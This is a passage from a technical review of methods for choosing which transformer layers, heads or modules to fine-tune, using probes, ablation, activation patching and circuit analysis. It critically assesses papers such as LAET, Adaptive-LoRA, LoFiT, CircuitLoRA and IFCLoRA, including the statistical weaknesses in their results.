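To check the procedure itself, Jalal-Kamali shuffled the labels 200 times for each layer and repeated every step, including the choice of λ. From layer 16 upwards, accuracy with the real labels was higher than in all 200 shuffled runs, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005.

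A shuffled test set has no pattern to find, so this check can't detect a probe that has memorised words. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to detect this in 2019. A control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them in new sentences must have memorised which word gets which label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Ranking layers by selectivity can give a different order from ranking them by accuracy. In ELMo, an early language model, probes on the first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on the second, but the second-layer probes were much more selective.

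A text-only baseline measures how accurate a classifier can be without the model. Acharya and colleagues used the task of counting how many times a given letter occurs in a word. Always guessing the most common count was right 31% of the time, while a predictor that used only the word's length was right 44% of the time, because the way the sample was built made long words likely to have high counts. The probes beat the best text-only predictor in only 2 of the 16 models. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* describes a similar problem with pairs of sentences that differ in one morally loaded word. Probes separated the two kinds of sentence with 96% accuracy, but a classifier that used only the words reached 86%.

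A small model can serve as a stronger baseline. Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of probe on Llama-3.2-1B, which had not produced any of the responses. That probe reached a balanced accuracy of 72%, compared with 86.6% for the best layer of the 70B model. So a good part of the 70B result came from differences in how ambiguous the prompts were, which any competent model would represent.

The final control is to choose the layer on one set of data and report its accuracy on another. Using the same data for both exaggerates the accuracy, because the highest score among many layers is partly due to luck. Acharya and colleagues choose the layer on some parts of their data and report its accuracy on another part. Skipping this step would have raised their accuracies by only 0.1 to 1.9 points, but differences between neighbouring layers are often no larger.

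The text-only and small-model baselines help determine whether the profile is worth interpreting, but they don't help choose between layers. Each baseline is a single number for the whole profile, so subtracting it lowers every layer's score equally and leaves the ranking unchanged.

### An invented profile

The following invented profile shows probe accuracy at each layer of a 12-layer model, measured on 500 test items for a label with two equally common values.

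| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 52 | 55 | 61 | 70 | 79 | 86 | 88 | 88 | 88 | 87 | 84 | 80 |

At accuracies near 88%, the standard error is about 1.5 points. Layers 7, 8 and 9 tie exactly, and layer 10 gets only five fewer test items right.

The probe at layer 6 gets ten fewer items right than the probe at layer 8. Both are tested on the same 500 items, so the gap comes entirely from items that only one of them gets right. Whether the gap is real depends on how many such items there are, which the plot doesn't show. If there are 50, with layer 8 right on 30 and layer 6 right on 20, the standard error of the gap is about seven items, so chance could easily explain it. If there are only 20, split 15 to 5, the standard error is about 4.5 items and the gap is probably real.

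The peak is therefore a tie across at least four layers, and naming a single "best layer" would be falsely precise. Jiang found similar ties in small networks trained to track nested brackets. Every type of network reached exactly 100% probe accuracy on two to four consecutive layers, so the top-scoring layer changed with the random seed. To get a stable answer, Jiang takes the lowest layer within half a point of the maximum, which would be layer 7 in the invented profile.

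That rule makes sense for reporting where a label first becomes readable. Someone who wants to train one of the tied layers has a reason to prefer the highest, because LoRA takes 16 units of compute per example on layer 9 alone and 18 on layer 7 alone.

When a label is easy to predict, probes can score about equally well at every layer, so their accuracy can't be used to rank the layers. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* probed a 16-layer model, OLMo-2 1B, during early training. The average probe accuracy over all layers had reached about 95% by step 4,000 and stayed there for the next 32,000 steps. The paper suggests measuring how much random noise can be added to each layer's activations before the probe fails.

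This noise measure varies between layers mostly because activations are about eight times larger in the late layers than in the early ones, so the same amount of noise disturbs the late layers less. Late layers seemed to tolerate 7 to 15 times as much noise as early layers, but correcting for scale reduced the ratio to about 2. The paper does not test whether noise tolerance is useful for choosing which layers to train.

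### Three choices from one profile

Suppose the 500 items in the invented example come from the task an engineer wants the model to learn, and the engineer has enough compute to train three or four layers. The engineer could use the profile to justify three different choices of layers.

| Choice | Layers | Reason | LoRA compute per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the peak | 7–9 | The label is easiest to read here, so the relevant processing may be here too | 18 units |
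| Below the peak | 3–6 | Accuracy rises from 55% to 86% across these layers, so they may be building the information | 22 units |
| Above the peak | 10–12 | Accuracy falls before the output, so the model may be losing information it needs | 15 units |

Each of these reasons can be questioned. If the layers at the peak hold the label only because earlier layers computed it, training the peak layers might change little. The layers below the peak may need no correction, since they already turn an almost unreadable label into a readable one. Above the peak, the fall in probe accuracy may be harmless if the later layers have put the information into a form that the model can still use but a linear probe reads less well.

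The choices also look a lot like the simple rules. Layers 10 to 12 are the last few layers, and the other two sets are near the middle of the network, one a little higher and one a little lower. An engineer who already favours one of these rules could find support for it in the profile.

The disagreement is about what training would do, so more careful probing would not settle it. A layer's readability is also an unreliable guide to what happens when its activations change. In every pretrained model Jiang tested, deleting the probe's direction did the most damage at a layer other than the most readable one.

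### What a probe implies about fine-tuning

A probe directly informs one choice, the layer above which to fine-tune, but only to a limited extent. *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Choi, Jung and Watanabe, 2023) shows that probing a layer and fine-tuning everything above it are versions of the same operation.

Let hᵢ be the activations of layer i in a network with L layers. The two procedures predict the label as follows:

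Probe at layer i: softmax(V hᵢ + b)

Fine-tuning above layer i: softmax(V f(hᵢ) + b)

Here f stands for layers i + 1 to L. In both cases layers 1 to i stay frozen, so hᵢ is a fixed input, and training minimises the same loss. The only difference is that training a linear probe adjusts just V and b, while fine-tuning also adjusts the weights inside f. Fine-tuning the layers above i is therefore the same as training a much larger probe on layer i.

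In a transformer, fine-tuning the layers above layer i along with a linear classifier can reproduce any linear probe at layer i, apart from some rescaling. If those layers all learned to add nothing, their output f(hᵢ) would equal their input hᵢ, leaving only the linear classifier. Given enough data and successful training, fine-tuning should therefore do at least as well as the linear probe.

The score at layer 7 is evidence about freezing layers 1 to 7 and training layers 8 to 12. In the invented example, that plan should reach roughly 88% or better. With LoRA, it would take 17 units of compute per example, or 10 if the engineer stores the output of layer 7, compared with 24 for training every layer. The score is much weaker evidence about training layer 7, because doing so would change the activations the probe used.

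The bound only works in one direction. The 61% at layer 3 is no reason to avoid freezing just the first three layers, because a larger probe on layer 3 might do far better than a linear one. Choi and colleagues explain this with mutual information, a measure of how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the label. The true amount can't rise with depth, whatever the profile shows. (This holds for a layer's activations as a whole. At a single token the information can increase, because attention brings it in from other tokens.)

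A probe estimates this quantity as the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activations, minus the probe's average loss. The estimate is too low whenever the probe can't use the form the information is in.

Choi and colleagues tested the idea on XLS-R, a speech model with 24 layers. On a task with 76 spoken words, the linear probes' estimate rose towards the middle layers and then fell. Fine-tuning the layers above the one being tested gave a higher estimate throughout, with a much smaller fall in the later layers. Those layers still contained the information, but not in a linear form. Probes with one hidden layer gave estimates between the two.

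These results bear on the third choice in the invented example, training above the peak to stop the model from losing information. At least in this speech model, a falling linear profile was poor evidence that the model had lost anything important. The profile's shape also depended on the label. It did not fall for phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, and it fell less for words when there were fewer of them to tell apart.

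However, fine-tuning was slightly less accurate than linear probes on some of the earlier layers, even though its information estimate was higher. A larger probe can do better in principle and still do worse on a particular dataset, so the 88% in the example is expected but not guaranteed.

### Predicting which model will fine-tune well

Earlier work used probes to predict fine-tuning results but did not choose layers. In *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022) started with five small language models of 12 layers each. They damaged four of them by training them on scrambled Wikipedia text for different lengths of time, which gave 25 models of varying quality.

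In one study, researchers probed every layer of several models on seven linguistic tasks, such as detecting the tense of a verb or the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree, which gave 84 scores per model. They also fine-tuned each model on six language-understanding tasks and used linear regression to predict the results from the probe scores. A regression on only three of the scores had 42% to 81% less prediction error, depending on the task, than a regression on random numbers.

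Those figures are probably too optimistic. There are about 95,000 ways to pick three scores from 84, and Zhu and colleagues tried all of them for each task and reported the best. With only 25 models, some combinations will predict well by luck, and they did not run the same search for the random baseline. Probing did save compute, though. Fine-tuning on the six tasks took about 30 hours on a GPU, while probing took 0.7 hours on a GPU and 1.3 hours on a CPU.

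The most useful part of the study for layer selection is Zhu and colleagues' warning that the layers whose scores best predict fine-tuning results are not the same as the layers with the highest probe accuracy. Layer 1 scores on tree depth and on whether an object is singular or plural helped to explain the results on all six tasks, although later layers generally hold more grammatical information. A likely reason is that a score can only predict differences between models if it varies between them. If all 25 models score 95% at some layer, that score can't predict which models will do better after fine-tuning, even though the probe reads the information accurately.

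The study compares whole models, so it can help someone decide which model to fine-tune. It gives no evidence that training the most predictive layers, or the most accurate ones, works better than training other layers.

### LAET

LAET uses probe scores to decide which layers to train. Its probe is a nonlinear network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. It uses the same weights for every layer, so a layer can score badly because its activations are in a different format from the others', even if a probe trained only on that layer would score well.

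After training the shared probe, LAET computes accuracy and F1 for each layer. (F1 combines how many of the cases a classifier flags are correct with how many of the correct cases it finds.) For each measure it takes the standard deviation across layers and sets a margin of half that amount. The text of the paper and its pseudocode then give different rules:

- In the text, LAET drops a layer if some other layer beats it by at least the margin on both measures.
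- In the pseudocode, LAET keeps a layer only if it is within the margin of the best score on both measures.

The second rule is stricter because it excludes any layer that falls short on one measure. The paper's layer counts for different margins fit the first rule but are hard to reconcile with the second.

When accuracy and F1 rise and fall together, the two rules give the same result. In the invented profile, the standard deviation is about 13 points, so the margin is 6.5 points, the cut-off is 81.5%, and LAET would keep layers 6 to 11. This handles ties sensibly because it keeps the whole plateau instead of a single layer.

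However, the width of the margin depends little on measurement error. In the example, it is wide because the first three layers score badly. If the label were easy and every layer scored between 94% and 96%, the standard deviation might be 0.6 points and the margin 0.3 points, or fewer than two of the 500 test items. Noise would then largely determine which layers LAET selects.

After selecting layers, LAET freezes the others and trains all the weights of the selected layers together with the probe. The finished system takes a prediction from each selected layer and outputs the majority vote.

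The main tests cover 23 financial datasets and three models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Two more datasets cover ethics and medical tweets. LAET typically kept 15 to 22 layers. With the largest model, Phi-3.5-mini, it beat LoRA by 4 to 9 points on the text-classification tasks. It beat DoRA, a LoRA variant that handles the size and direction of weights separately, by 2 to 4 points on the same tasks. It did slightly worse than both on the one regression task in that group.

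Some of these gaps are small given the amount of test data. On a dataset about the tone of central-bank statements, LAET scored 70% and LoRA 66%, but the test set had only 100 items, so the difference is four items. On several of the risk datasets, high accuracy means little. On one fraud-detection dataset, LAET reports 100% accuracy but a Matthews correlation of zero. That correlation measures how well predictions track the true labels, and a system that called every transaction honest would score zero. *LAET* notes that on such imbalanced data the probe scores are nearly the same at every depth, so they can't guide the choice of layers. Predicting stock movements had a similar problem, with probe accuracy often around 50% at every layer.

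The gains were larger outside finance. On medical tweets, LAET with Phi-3.5-mini reached 84%, compared with 72% for DoRA and 67% for LoRA. But the table with these results lists the same scores for LoRA and another variant, AdaLoRA, in all twelve entries, which looks like a copying error.

Even if every number is right, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing layers by probe, because LAET differs from LoRA in at least two other ways. It trains full weights, and it adds a vote over several layers. In one configuration, its 17 selected layers contained about 2 billion trainable parameters, far more than LoRA adapters normally have. The paper also gives no settings for the LoRA runs.

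A fair test would keep the full-weight training and the vote and change only which layers are trained, for instance the last 17 or a random 17. *LAET* does not include this comparison. It also does not test the frozen model with its trained probe and vote, which would show how much of the accuracy is available without changing any layer.

### Using probes to decide what to freeze

LAET uses a high probe score as a reason to train a layer. In *Probing-Guided Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Balancing Linguistic Adaptation and Safety*, Tiwari (2025) proposes that the decision to train a high-scoring layer should depend on what the probe measures. The aim is to make a chatbot better at persuasion and negotiation without making it more likely to produce toxic or biased text.

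Tiwari plans to probe the attention heads (the separate units that make up attention in each layer) and MLPs of Llama-3.1 8B. Some probes would detect language suited to the situation, such as an empathetic or assertive style, and others would detect unsafe output. Tiwari describes two ways to use the results. One is to apply LoRA only to the parts linked to style and freeze the parts linked to safety. The other is to train both, with stronger updates to the style parts and weaker updates to the safety parts.

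This resolves part of the ambiguity about high scores, because the engineer decides in advance which information should change and which should stay the same. Some ambiguity remains, because a probe for toxicity finds the parts from which toxicity can be read, which may not be the parts that keep the model from being toxic. The proposal also has no rule for a part that scores high on both kinds of feature.

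Tiwari names datasets for persuasion, negotiation, toxicity and bias, and plans to compare the method with ordinary LoRA. The three-page abstract lists only expected results and does not test whether freezing the parts with high safety scores protects the model's behaviour.

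## Removing layers and tracing circuits

A probe can find information in a model without showing whether the model uses it. Ablation tests this, at least roughly, by removing a part's output and measuring how the answer changes. Several methods then train the parts that matter most to the current answer.

### Ablation and activation patching

Each part of a transformer adds its output to the running representation, so removing one is simple. To ablate an MLP, the software changes

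h″ = h′ + MLP(h′) to h″ = h′

and lets the later layers run as usual on the altered vector.

Activation patching replaces the output of one part of a network with the output that part gives on a different input. It needs pairs of contrasting inputs, called clean and corrupt (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026, *CircuitKIT*). Suppose the clean prompt asks for the capital of France and the corrupt prompt asks for the capital of Italy. The experimenter runs the corrupt prompt and saves every part's output, then runs the clean prompt with one part's output overwritten by the saved version. The part's score is how far the answer moves from Paris towards Rome.

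A probe could detect "France" in dozens of layers, but patching gives a high score only to parts whose information about the country affects the answer. Researchers have therefore also used patching to trace how models recall facts. A part that does the same thing for both prompts scores zero, even if the model could not form a sentence without it.

Patching each part separately takes one run per part. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients:

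effect of patching a part ≈ (a_corrupt − a_clean) · ∂F/∂a

Here a is the part's output and F is a number that summarises the answer, such as the score for Paris minus the score for Rome. A common refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupt and clean inputs, because the gradient at a single point can be close to zero even for a part that affects the answer. The highest-scoring parts and the connections between them form a circuit, a small subgraph meant to reproduce the model's behaviour on the task.

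The need for paired inputs is a practical obstacle because, for example, someone training a model on customer emails has no natural corrupt version of each email. Seth and colleagues consider this the main reason circuit-finding has been limited to a few standard tasks. Zeroing avoids the problem because it needs only ordinary inputs.

### What zeroing distorts

Zeroing has its own drawback. Zero is an arbitrary value, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for a part's output. Suppose one number in that output is always between 4.9 and 5.1. Only the small variation carries information about the input, but zeroing shifts the number by about 5, so the later layers receive a vector unlike any they received in training.

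Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set of inputs, which in this example shifts the number by at most 0.1. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean ablation differs from zeroing because it preserves information that is constant across the reference set and deletes only what varies. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a reduced model needed more parts to keep performing well when the rest were zeroed than when they were replaced with their averages.

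*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) distinguishes two effects of ablating part of a model. Deletion is the loss of the information that part carried, and spoofing is the harm done by the misleading value put in its place. A score used to choose layers for training should measure deletion, but a score based on zeroing combines both effects.

Zeroing can also make a part look less important than it is. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer is ablated, another changes its output to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same kind of repair across several model families when single attention heads were ablated. The repair was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect. One cause is the final LayerNorm, which rescales the running representation before it reaches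 the output head. If a contribution is missing, the rescaling can magnify the others.

Zeroing one layer at a time could give low scores to two layers that compensate for each other's removal, even though removing both would ruin the answer. Zeroing may still be useful for choosing which layers to train, since a diagnostic can be wrong about how the model works and still lead to layers that train well.

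### How Adaptive-LoRA chooses layers

Adaptive-LoRA, the method of Zuo and colleagues, is the clearest attempt to turn ablation into a layer selector. Their paper's title mentions path patching, a relative of activation patching, but the selection step uses plain zeroing on the frozen model:

1. Run an input x through the model. Record its most likely next token, t\*, and that token's probability, q.
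2. For each layer l, run the model with the attention output set to zero and record the new probability of t\*, q_A. Do the same with the MLP output to get q_M.
3. Compute the layer's score, I_l = average over inputs of ( |q − q_A| + |q − q_M| ).
4. Put LoRA adapters in the highest-scoring layers, about 30% of the total, and train them as usual.

A model might give its top token a probability of 0.60. If removing a layer's attention output lowers this to 0.45, and removing its MLP output instead raises it to 0.70, the layer scores 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25 on that input. The score adds absolute changes, so an output that lowers the token's probability counts as much as one that raises it by the same amount.

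The method needs no labels, since t\* is the model's own guess. That could be a problem on tasks the model gets wrong, where the score finds the layers behind the wrong answer. In a check on 500 labelled items, Zuo and colleagues used the correct answer in place of the guess. The two selections overlapped by 81%, and accuracy after training was 58.7% with the guess and 58.5% with the correct answer. (Overlap here means the number of layers in both sets divided by the number in at least one.)

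Zuo and colleagues also compared the scores with the same kind of measurement on models that already had trained adapters. Across five adapter configurations on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the rank correlation was between 0.63 and 0.89. This is weaker evidence than it seems because LoRA keeps all the model's original weights. The layers that mattered before training will therefore mostly still matter afterwards, whether or not they were the best ones to train.

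### Adaptive-LoRA against LoRA in every layer

The main results are average accuracies on eight sets of commonsense questions. All runs used rank 16, 10,000 training examples and one random seed.

| Model | Layers chosen | LoRA in all layers (%) | Adaptive-LoRA (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7 of 24 | 37.1 | 38.6 | +1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 of 28 | 56.9 | 59.1 | +2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11 of 36 | 66.9 | 68.8 | +1.9 |
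| LLaMA-3-3B | 8 of 28 | 61.2 | 62.4 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 of 36 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 20 of 64 | 87.3 | 87.1 | −0.2 |

Adaptive-LoRA's gain over full-depth LoRA is spread across all eight question sets on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but on Qwen2.5-3B nearly 90% of the average gain comes from PIQA, which tests everyday physical knowledge. Adaptive-LoRA scored 73.8% on PIQA and full-depth LoRA scored 60.6%. Full-depth LoRA had scored 76.0% at rank 8 and 74.2% at rank 32, so the 60.6% at rank 16 looks like a bad run. Without PIQA, the average advantage on Qwen2.5-3B is 0.3 points.

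Zuo and colleagues also report three runs for several models. The mean gain was 0.17 points on Qwen3-8B and 0.23 on Qwen3-32B, where the individual runs ranged from −0.2 to +0.5. Both mean gains are too small to distinguish from zero with three runs. The mean gains were 1.2 to 1.6 points on five configurations of other models with 3 to 13 billion parameters.

The evidence is mixed on whether the benefit disappears as models grow. LLaMA-13B gained 1.2 points, while the smaller Qwen3-8B gained almost nothing. In another test, with half the layers trained on 5,000 examples, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 1.3 points and a 7-billion-parameter one gained 0.2.

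### Do different tasks need different layers?

Running a diagnostic on every new task is worthwhile only if the best layers differ between tasks. Zuo and colleagues compared the top seven of 24 layers for four instruction datasets and found an average overlap of 39.5%. They measured this on Qwen2.5-0.5B with trained adapters, not on the frozen models that the selector uses.

An overlap of 39.5% corresponds to about four shared layers out of seven, whereas two random sets of seven would share about two. Three of the shared layers are always the first three in the network, so these account for most of the agreement between tasks. The Chinese and English versions of one dataset shared six layers.

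Tasks do seem to differ in which layers they select, but part of the apparent difference is measurement noise, because repeated measurements on one task also select different layers. With five fresh draws of 30 calibration inputs, the selections for each of six models overlapped by 62% to 75%. On the 0.5B model, the overlap was 65%, or between five and six shared layers out of seven.

The exact set selected may not matter much. With 10 calibration inputs, repeated selections on a 3B model overlapped by only 52%. Yet when Zuo and colleagues varied the number of inputs from 10 to 100 on the 1.5B model, accuracy stayed between 59.4% and 59.9%.

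Calibration with 30 inputs took 29 to 62 seconds on the four models timed, or 4% to 6% of the time needed to train LoRA in every layer. Those training runs were short, with only 1,000 examples. Calibration with 30 inputs takes less than 1% as long as a 1.5- to 2-hour fine-tuning run on Qwen2.5-1.5B. However, the 59.1% result on that model used 250 inputs, which at the same speed would take about six minutes, or roughly 5% of such a run.

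### Adaptive-LoRA against random, first and last layers

The main evidence on whether ablation identified good layers is the perplexity test on Chinese instructions. Perplexity was 12.32 with the 12 layers chosen by ablation, 16.42 with 12 random layers, and 5.75 with all 36. The comparison with full-depth LoRA does not show whether the layers chosen by ablation were good ones.

Zuo and colleagues' results show that training a few more layers helps more than choosing them well, though they emphasise the improvement over random layers. With 16 layers, perplexity was 11.71 for the first 16, 11.85 for a random set and 12.03 for the last 16, all lower than for the 12 layers chosen by ablation. At every size tested, training a random set with four more layers gave a lower perplexity than training the set chosen by ablation.

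Training the extra layers would take little more computation, because the unrestricted version of Adaptive-LoRA tends to select layers at the very bottom of the network, so the backward pass already runs through the whole model. That tendency also helps explain why the diagnostic nearly tied with the first-layers rule at 4 and 8 layers. Across the model families that Zuo and colleagues examined, the first 10–15% of layers consistently ranked among the top five.

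The paper's main claim is that training 30% of the layers, chosen by ablation, outperforms using LoRA in all layers. This claim combines results from two experiments that disagree on whether training fewer layers is better. In the accuracy tests, training fewer layers beat training all of them, but the chosen layers were not compared with random, first or last sets of the same size. In the perplexity test, the layers chosen by ablation beat those sets at 12 layers, but training all 36 was far better. Both results can be right, because a model may predict the training style less well and still answer more questions correctly. But neither experiment shows whether training eight random layers would also have scored 59% on the commonsense questions.

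A smaller experiment includes accuracy for random layers. With 5,000 examples, Qwen-3B reached 75.2% when the layers were chosen by ablation on English instructions and trained on the same dataset. It reached 73.5% when the layers were chosen on a code dataset and trained on the English instructions, and 70.2% with random layers. A five-point gain over random layers would be substantial, but Zuo and colleagues don't state which dataset they used to train the random layers or how many random sets they tried.

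The comparison with the last layers looks closer on two other datasets. With eight layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, averaged over two seeds, the results were:

| Layers | Perplexity, code | Perplexity, English instructions | Speed relative to full-depth LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by ablation from all 24 | 2.294 | 4.821 | 1.13 |
| Chosen by ablation from the upper half | 2.308 | 4.907 | 1.46 |
| Last eight | 2.343 | 5.031 | 1.61 |

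The speeds assume that the outputs of the frozen layers below the lowest adapter are already cached. After the same number of epochs, training the last eight layers gave 2% to 4% higher perplexity than training layers chosen without restriction, but it was about 40% faster. Choosing layers only from the upper half recovered more than half of the lost quality and kept most of the speedup, so it is probably the most useful version of the method for saving training time.

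### Choosing attention heads with LoFiT

A layer may contain dozens of attention heads, only some of which matter for a task. *LOFIT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) introduced LoFiT, a method that selects individual heads and trains one small vector for each. Both steps leave the original weights frozen.

The first step multiplies each number in a head's output z by a trainable factor:

z ← (1 + A) ⊙ z

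where ⊙ means multiplying number by number. Training adjusts A for every head in the model on a few hundred labelled examples, with a penalty that pushes most of the values towards zero. The heads with the largest ‖A‖ are the ones that training most wanted to change, and LoFiT keeps the top 3% to 10%. The second step discards A and trains a new vector v for each selected head, so that z ← z + v.

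LoFiT chooses attention heads by doing a short training run instead of measuring the frozen model. This tests more directly where an update would help, but it requires labelled data and a full backward pass.

Yin and colleagues tested the choice of heads by varying only that choice and keeping the second step the same. The table averages their results over Gemma-7B, Llama 2-7B and Llama 2-13B. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, MQuAKE tests reasoning from altered facts, and CLUTRR tests reasoning about family relationships.

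| How the heads were chosen | TruthfulQA (%) | MQuAKE (%) | CLUTRR (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest scaling factors (LoFiT) | 58.4 | 73.0 | 88.7 | 73.4 |
| Most accurate probes, one per head | 56.8 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
| Largest trained offsets | 49.7 | 71.4 | 88.6 | 69.9 |
| Random heads | 52.0 | 68.1 | 88.2 | 69.4 |
| All heads in the layer with the best probe | 43.6 | 72.7 | 85.2 | 67.2 |

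Heads selected by LoFiT beat random heads by 4.0 points on average. Heads selected by probes beat random heads by 2.5 points, without a first training run. This is better evidence for probes than *LAET* offers, but the benefit depended on the task. On CLUTRR, LoFiT was only half a point ahead of random, and the heads chosen by probes were almost two points behind it. Selecting a whole layer by probe accuracy did worst on average because of its poor results on TruthfulQA.

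Another experiment trained the vectors on heads selected for a different task, which can work worse than using random heads. For TruthfulQA on Llama 2-13B, the heads LoFiT selected for that task reached 56.7%, random heads 54.3%, and heads selected for MQuAKE 49.0%. On CLUTRR, the source of the heads again made little difference.

With 10% of the heads, LoFiT scored close to ordinary LoRA. Its average on these three datasets was 1.2 points lower than LoRA's for Gemma-7B, 1.5 higher for Llama 2-7B and 0.5 higher for Llama 2-13B. On commonsense and maths questions, it was 1.3 points lower for both Llama models. LoFiT's final model had 12,000 to 20,000 trained parameters, while LoRA's had 3 to 7 million. With so few parameters to adjust, their location probably matters more than that of LoRA adapters, so the 4-point gain may not carry over to choosing layers for LoRA.

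### Training the parts of a circuit

Researchers can also use circuit-finding methods to choose what to train. The largest reported advantage over a random choice comes from image classifiers. Kialy and Ben-Artzi (2026), in *Adaptation Circuits for Compute-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, score the 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs of a vision transformer with EAP-IG before any training. The clean input is a training image, and the corrupt input is that image with its patches shuffled. They temporarily attach an untrained classifier with tiny random weights to get a number F to differentiate. They divide each score by the part's size, select at least one head from every layer where possible, and fine-tune the full weights of the selected parts.

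On a subset of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, this method reached 90.4%, compared with 79.8% for random parts with the same number of parameters. The gap is hard to attribute to chance, as the standard deviations over seeds were below one point. However, the result fell to 86.1% when the throwaway classifier was given larger random weights, and a good selector shouldn't depend so much on a detail unrelated to the task.

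The method's main advantage over other fine-tuning methods was speed. Across 19 image tasks, it averaged 73.6%, almost the same as the best alternative's 73.7%, but it reached its best result after an average of 24 epochs, while the alternatives needed 35 to 72. When Kialy and Ben-Artzi retuned the alternatives for short runs on six of the tasks, the method still led by 0.7 to 1.0 points. Finding the circuit took about as long as two epochs of training.

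*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) uses a similar approach to adapt language models to languages with little training data. It trains only the heads in a circuit and the LayerNorm weights, which make up about 2.4% of the parameters of two small Llama models.

*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents CircuitLoRA, which keeps adapters in every layer and uses circuits to decide which ones should be larger. It compares the model's circuits before and after fine-tuning and adds up the changes in the connections at each layer. The five layers with the most change get adapters of rank 32, and the other 19 get rank 8.

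CircuitLoRA requires a complete fine-tuning run before the main one, so it can't save training time on a single task. It is closer to a method for improving a second run than to a usual diagnostic.

Wang and colleagues tested CircuitLoRA on Pythia-1.4B with nine sets of arithmetic and other maths exercises, averaging five runs for each. It beat LoRA of rank 16 by about 2.5 points on average while using slightly fewer parameters. It also beat a version that put the larger adapters in five randomly chosen layers, by 4.0 points. The random version did worse than plain LoRA, so uneven ranks alone did not help.

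The learning rates complicate this result. In CircuitLoRA, the five selected layers had their own rate, usually higher than the 0.0003 used elsewhere. The rate was twice as high on number sequences, the task with the largest gain over plain LoRA, 8.8 points. On multiplication and division, the rate was lower and the gain was half a point. Wang and colleagues describe these separate rates only for CircuitLoRA, so the random version may not have had them.

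The larger setting, listed as rank 64 in the selected layers and 32 in the others, is also reported inconsistently. Its parameter share is given as 1.42%, less than the 1.75% for LoRA with rank 32 everywhere, which is impossible if no layer has a rank below 32. A rank of 16 in the other layers would fit the 1.42% figure. Either the ranks or the parameter count must be wrong, so it is unclear how to interpret this version's average gain of 1.2 points over rank-32 LoRA.

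### IFCLoRA

IFCLoRA, from Zhang, Liu and Cheng (2026), in *IFCLoRA*, also varies the ranks but sets them before training. It works on the four weight matrices in each attention part (query, key, value and output), which this description calls modules. The method has four stages:

1. Zero the output of module i and measure how much the outputs of the next 15 modules change, averaged over 128 examples. These changes are the weights of a network of connections between modules.
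2. Follow the connections forwards from the input side and backwards from the output side. A module gets a high flow score f if influence from the input reaches it and its own influence reaches the output.
3. Combine f with a measure g of how sensitive the training loss is to the module's output: score = f^0.75 × g^0.25.
4. Convert the scores into ranks between 2 and 32, keeping the average at 8.

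Unlike in Adaptive-LoRA, a module can score well in the first stage by affecting later modules that lead to the output, even if zeroing it alone barely changes the final answer. IFCLoRA also uses the recorded changes to set the adapters' initial values.

On the maths test GSM8K, IFCLoRA scored 72.5% with LLaMA-3.1-8B, compared with 67.8% for LoRA of rank 8. With LLaMA 2-7B, the scores were 55.6% and 42.1%. Zhang and colleagues ran a useful control in which they shuffled the uneven ranks among the modules. Together with their other results, it shows how much each ingredient contributes:

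| Arrangement | LLaMA-3.1-8B (%) | LLaMA 2-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA with rank 8 everywhere | 67.8 | 42.1 |
| IFCLoRA's ranks, shuffled among modules | 68.8 | 46.4 |
| IFCLoRA's ranks in their intended places | 71.1 | 51.7 |
| The same, with IFCLoRA's initial values | 72.5 | 55.6 |

Putting the ranks in the right places added 2.3 points on LLaMA-3.1-8B and 5.3 on LLaMA 2-7B, less than half of the total gain in each case. This is still some of the better evidence that a diagnostic can find useful places for adapters. Shuffling the ranks also changes the number of parameters in LLaMA-3.1-8B, because its modules differ in size, but not in LLaMA 2-7B, where they are all the same size.

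The overall gain over LoRA is less informative because the LoRA baseline seems weak. LoRA+, which differs from LoRA only in giving the two adapter matrices different learning rates, scored 52.0% on LLaMA 2-7B, almost 10 points above plain LoRA. IFCLoRA's lead over LoRA+ was 3.7 points on that model and 1.2 on LLaMA-3.1-8B.

The closest competitor was GoRA, which sets ranks from gradients. It scored 72.2% on GSM8K with LLaMA-3.1-8B, but its 0.3-point difference from IFCLoRA is smaller than the variation between seeds. With LLaMA 2-7B, IFCLoRA led by 1.4 points. On each model, IFCLoRA scored higher on one of the two other tests, coding and conversation, and GoRA scored higher on the other.

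IFCLoRA doesn't reduce training time, since every module keeps an adapter of at least rank 2. Training took 3 hours and 32 minutes, about the same as LoRA, and calibration added 34 minutes. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, IFCLoRA showed no clear improvement over a method that uses gradients alone.

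## Gradient, similarity and weight measures

Gradient, similarity and weight measures show how much the loss would fall if a layer changed, how much the layer alters its input, or how large its weights are, but not what the layer represents. Most take less work than an ablation sweep, so a probe or circuit method for choosing layers has to outperform them as well as the simple rules.

### Dividing the gradient by the activation size

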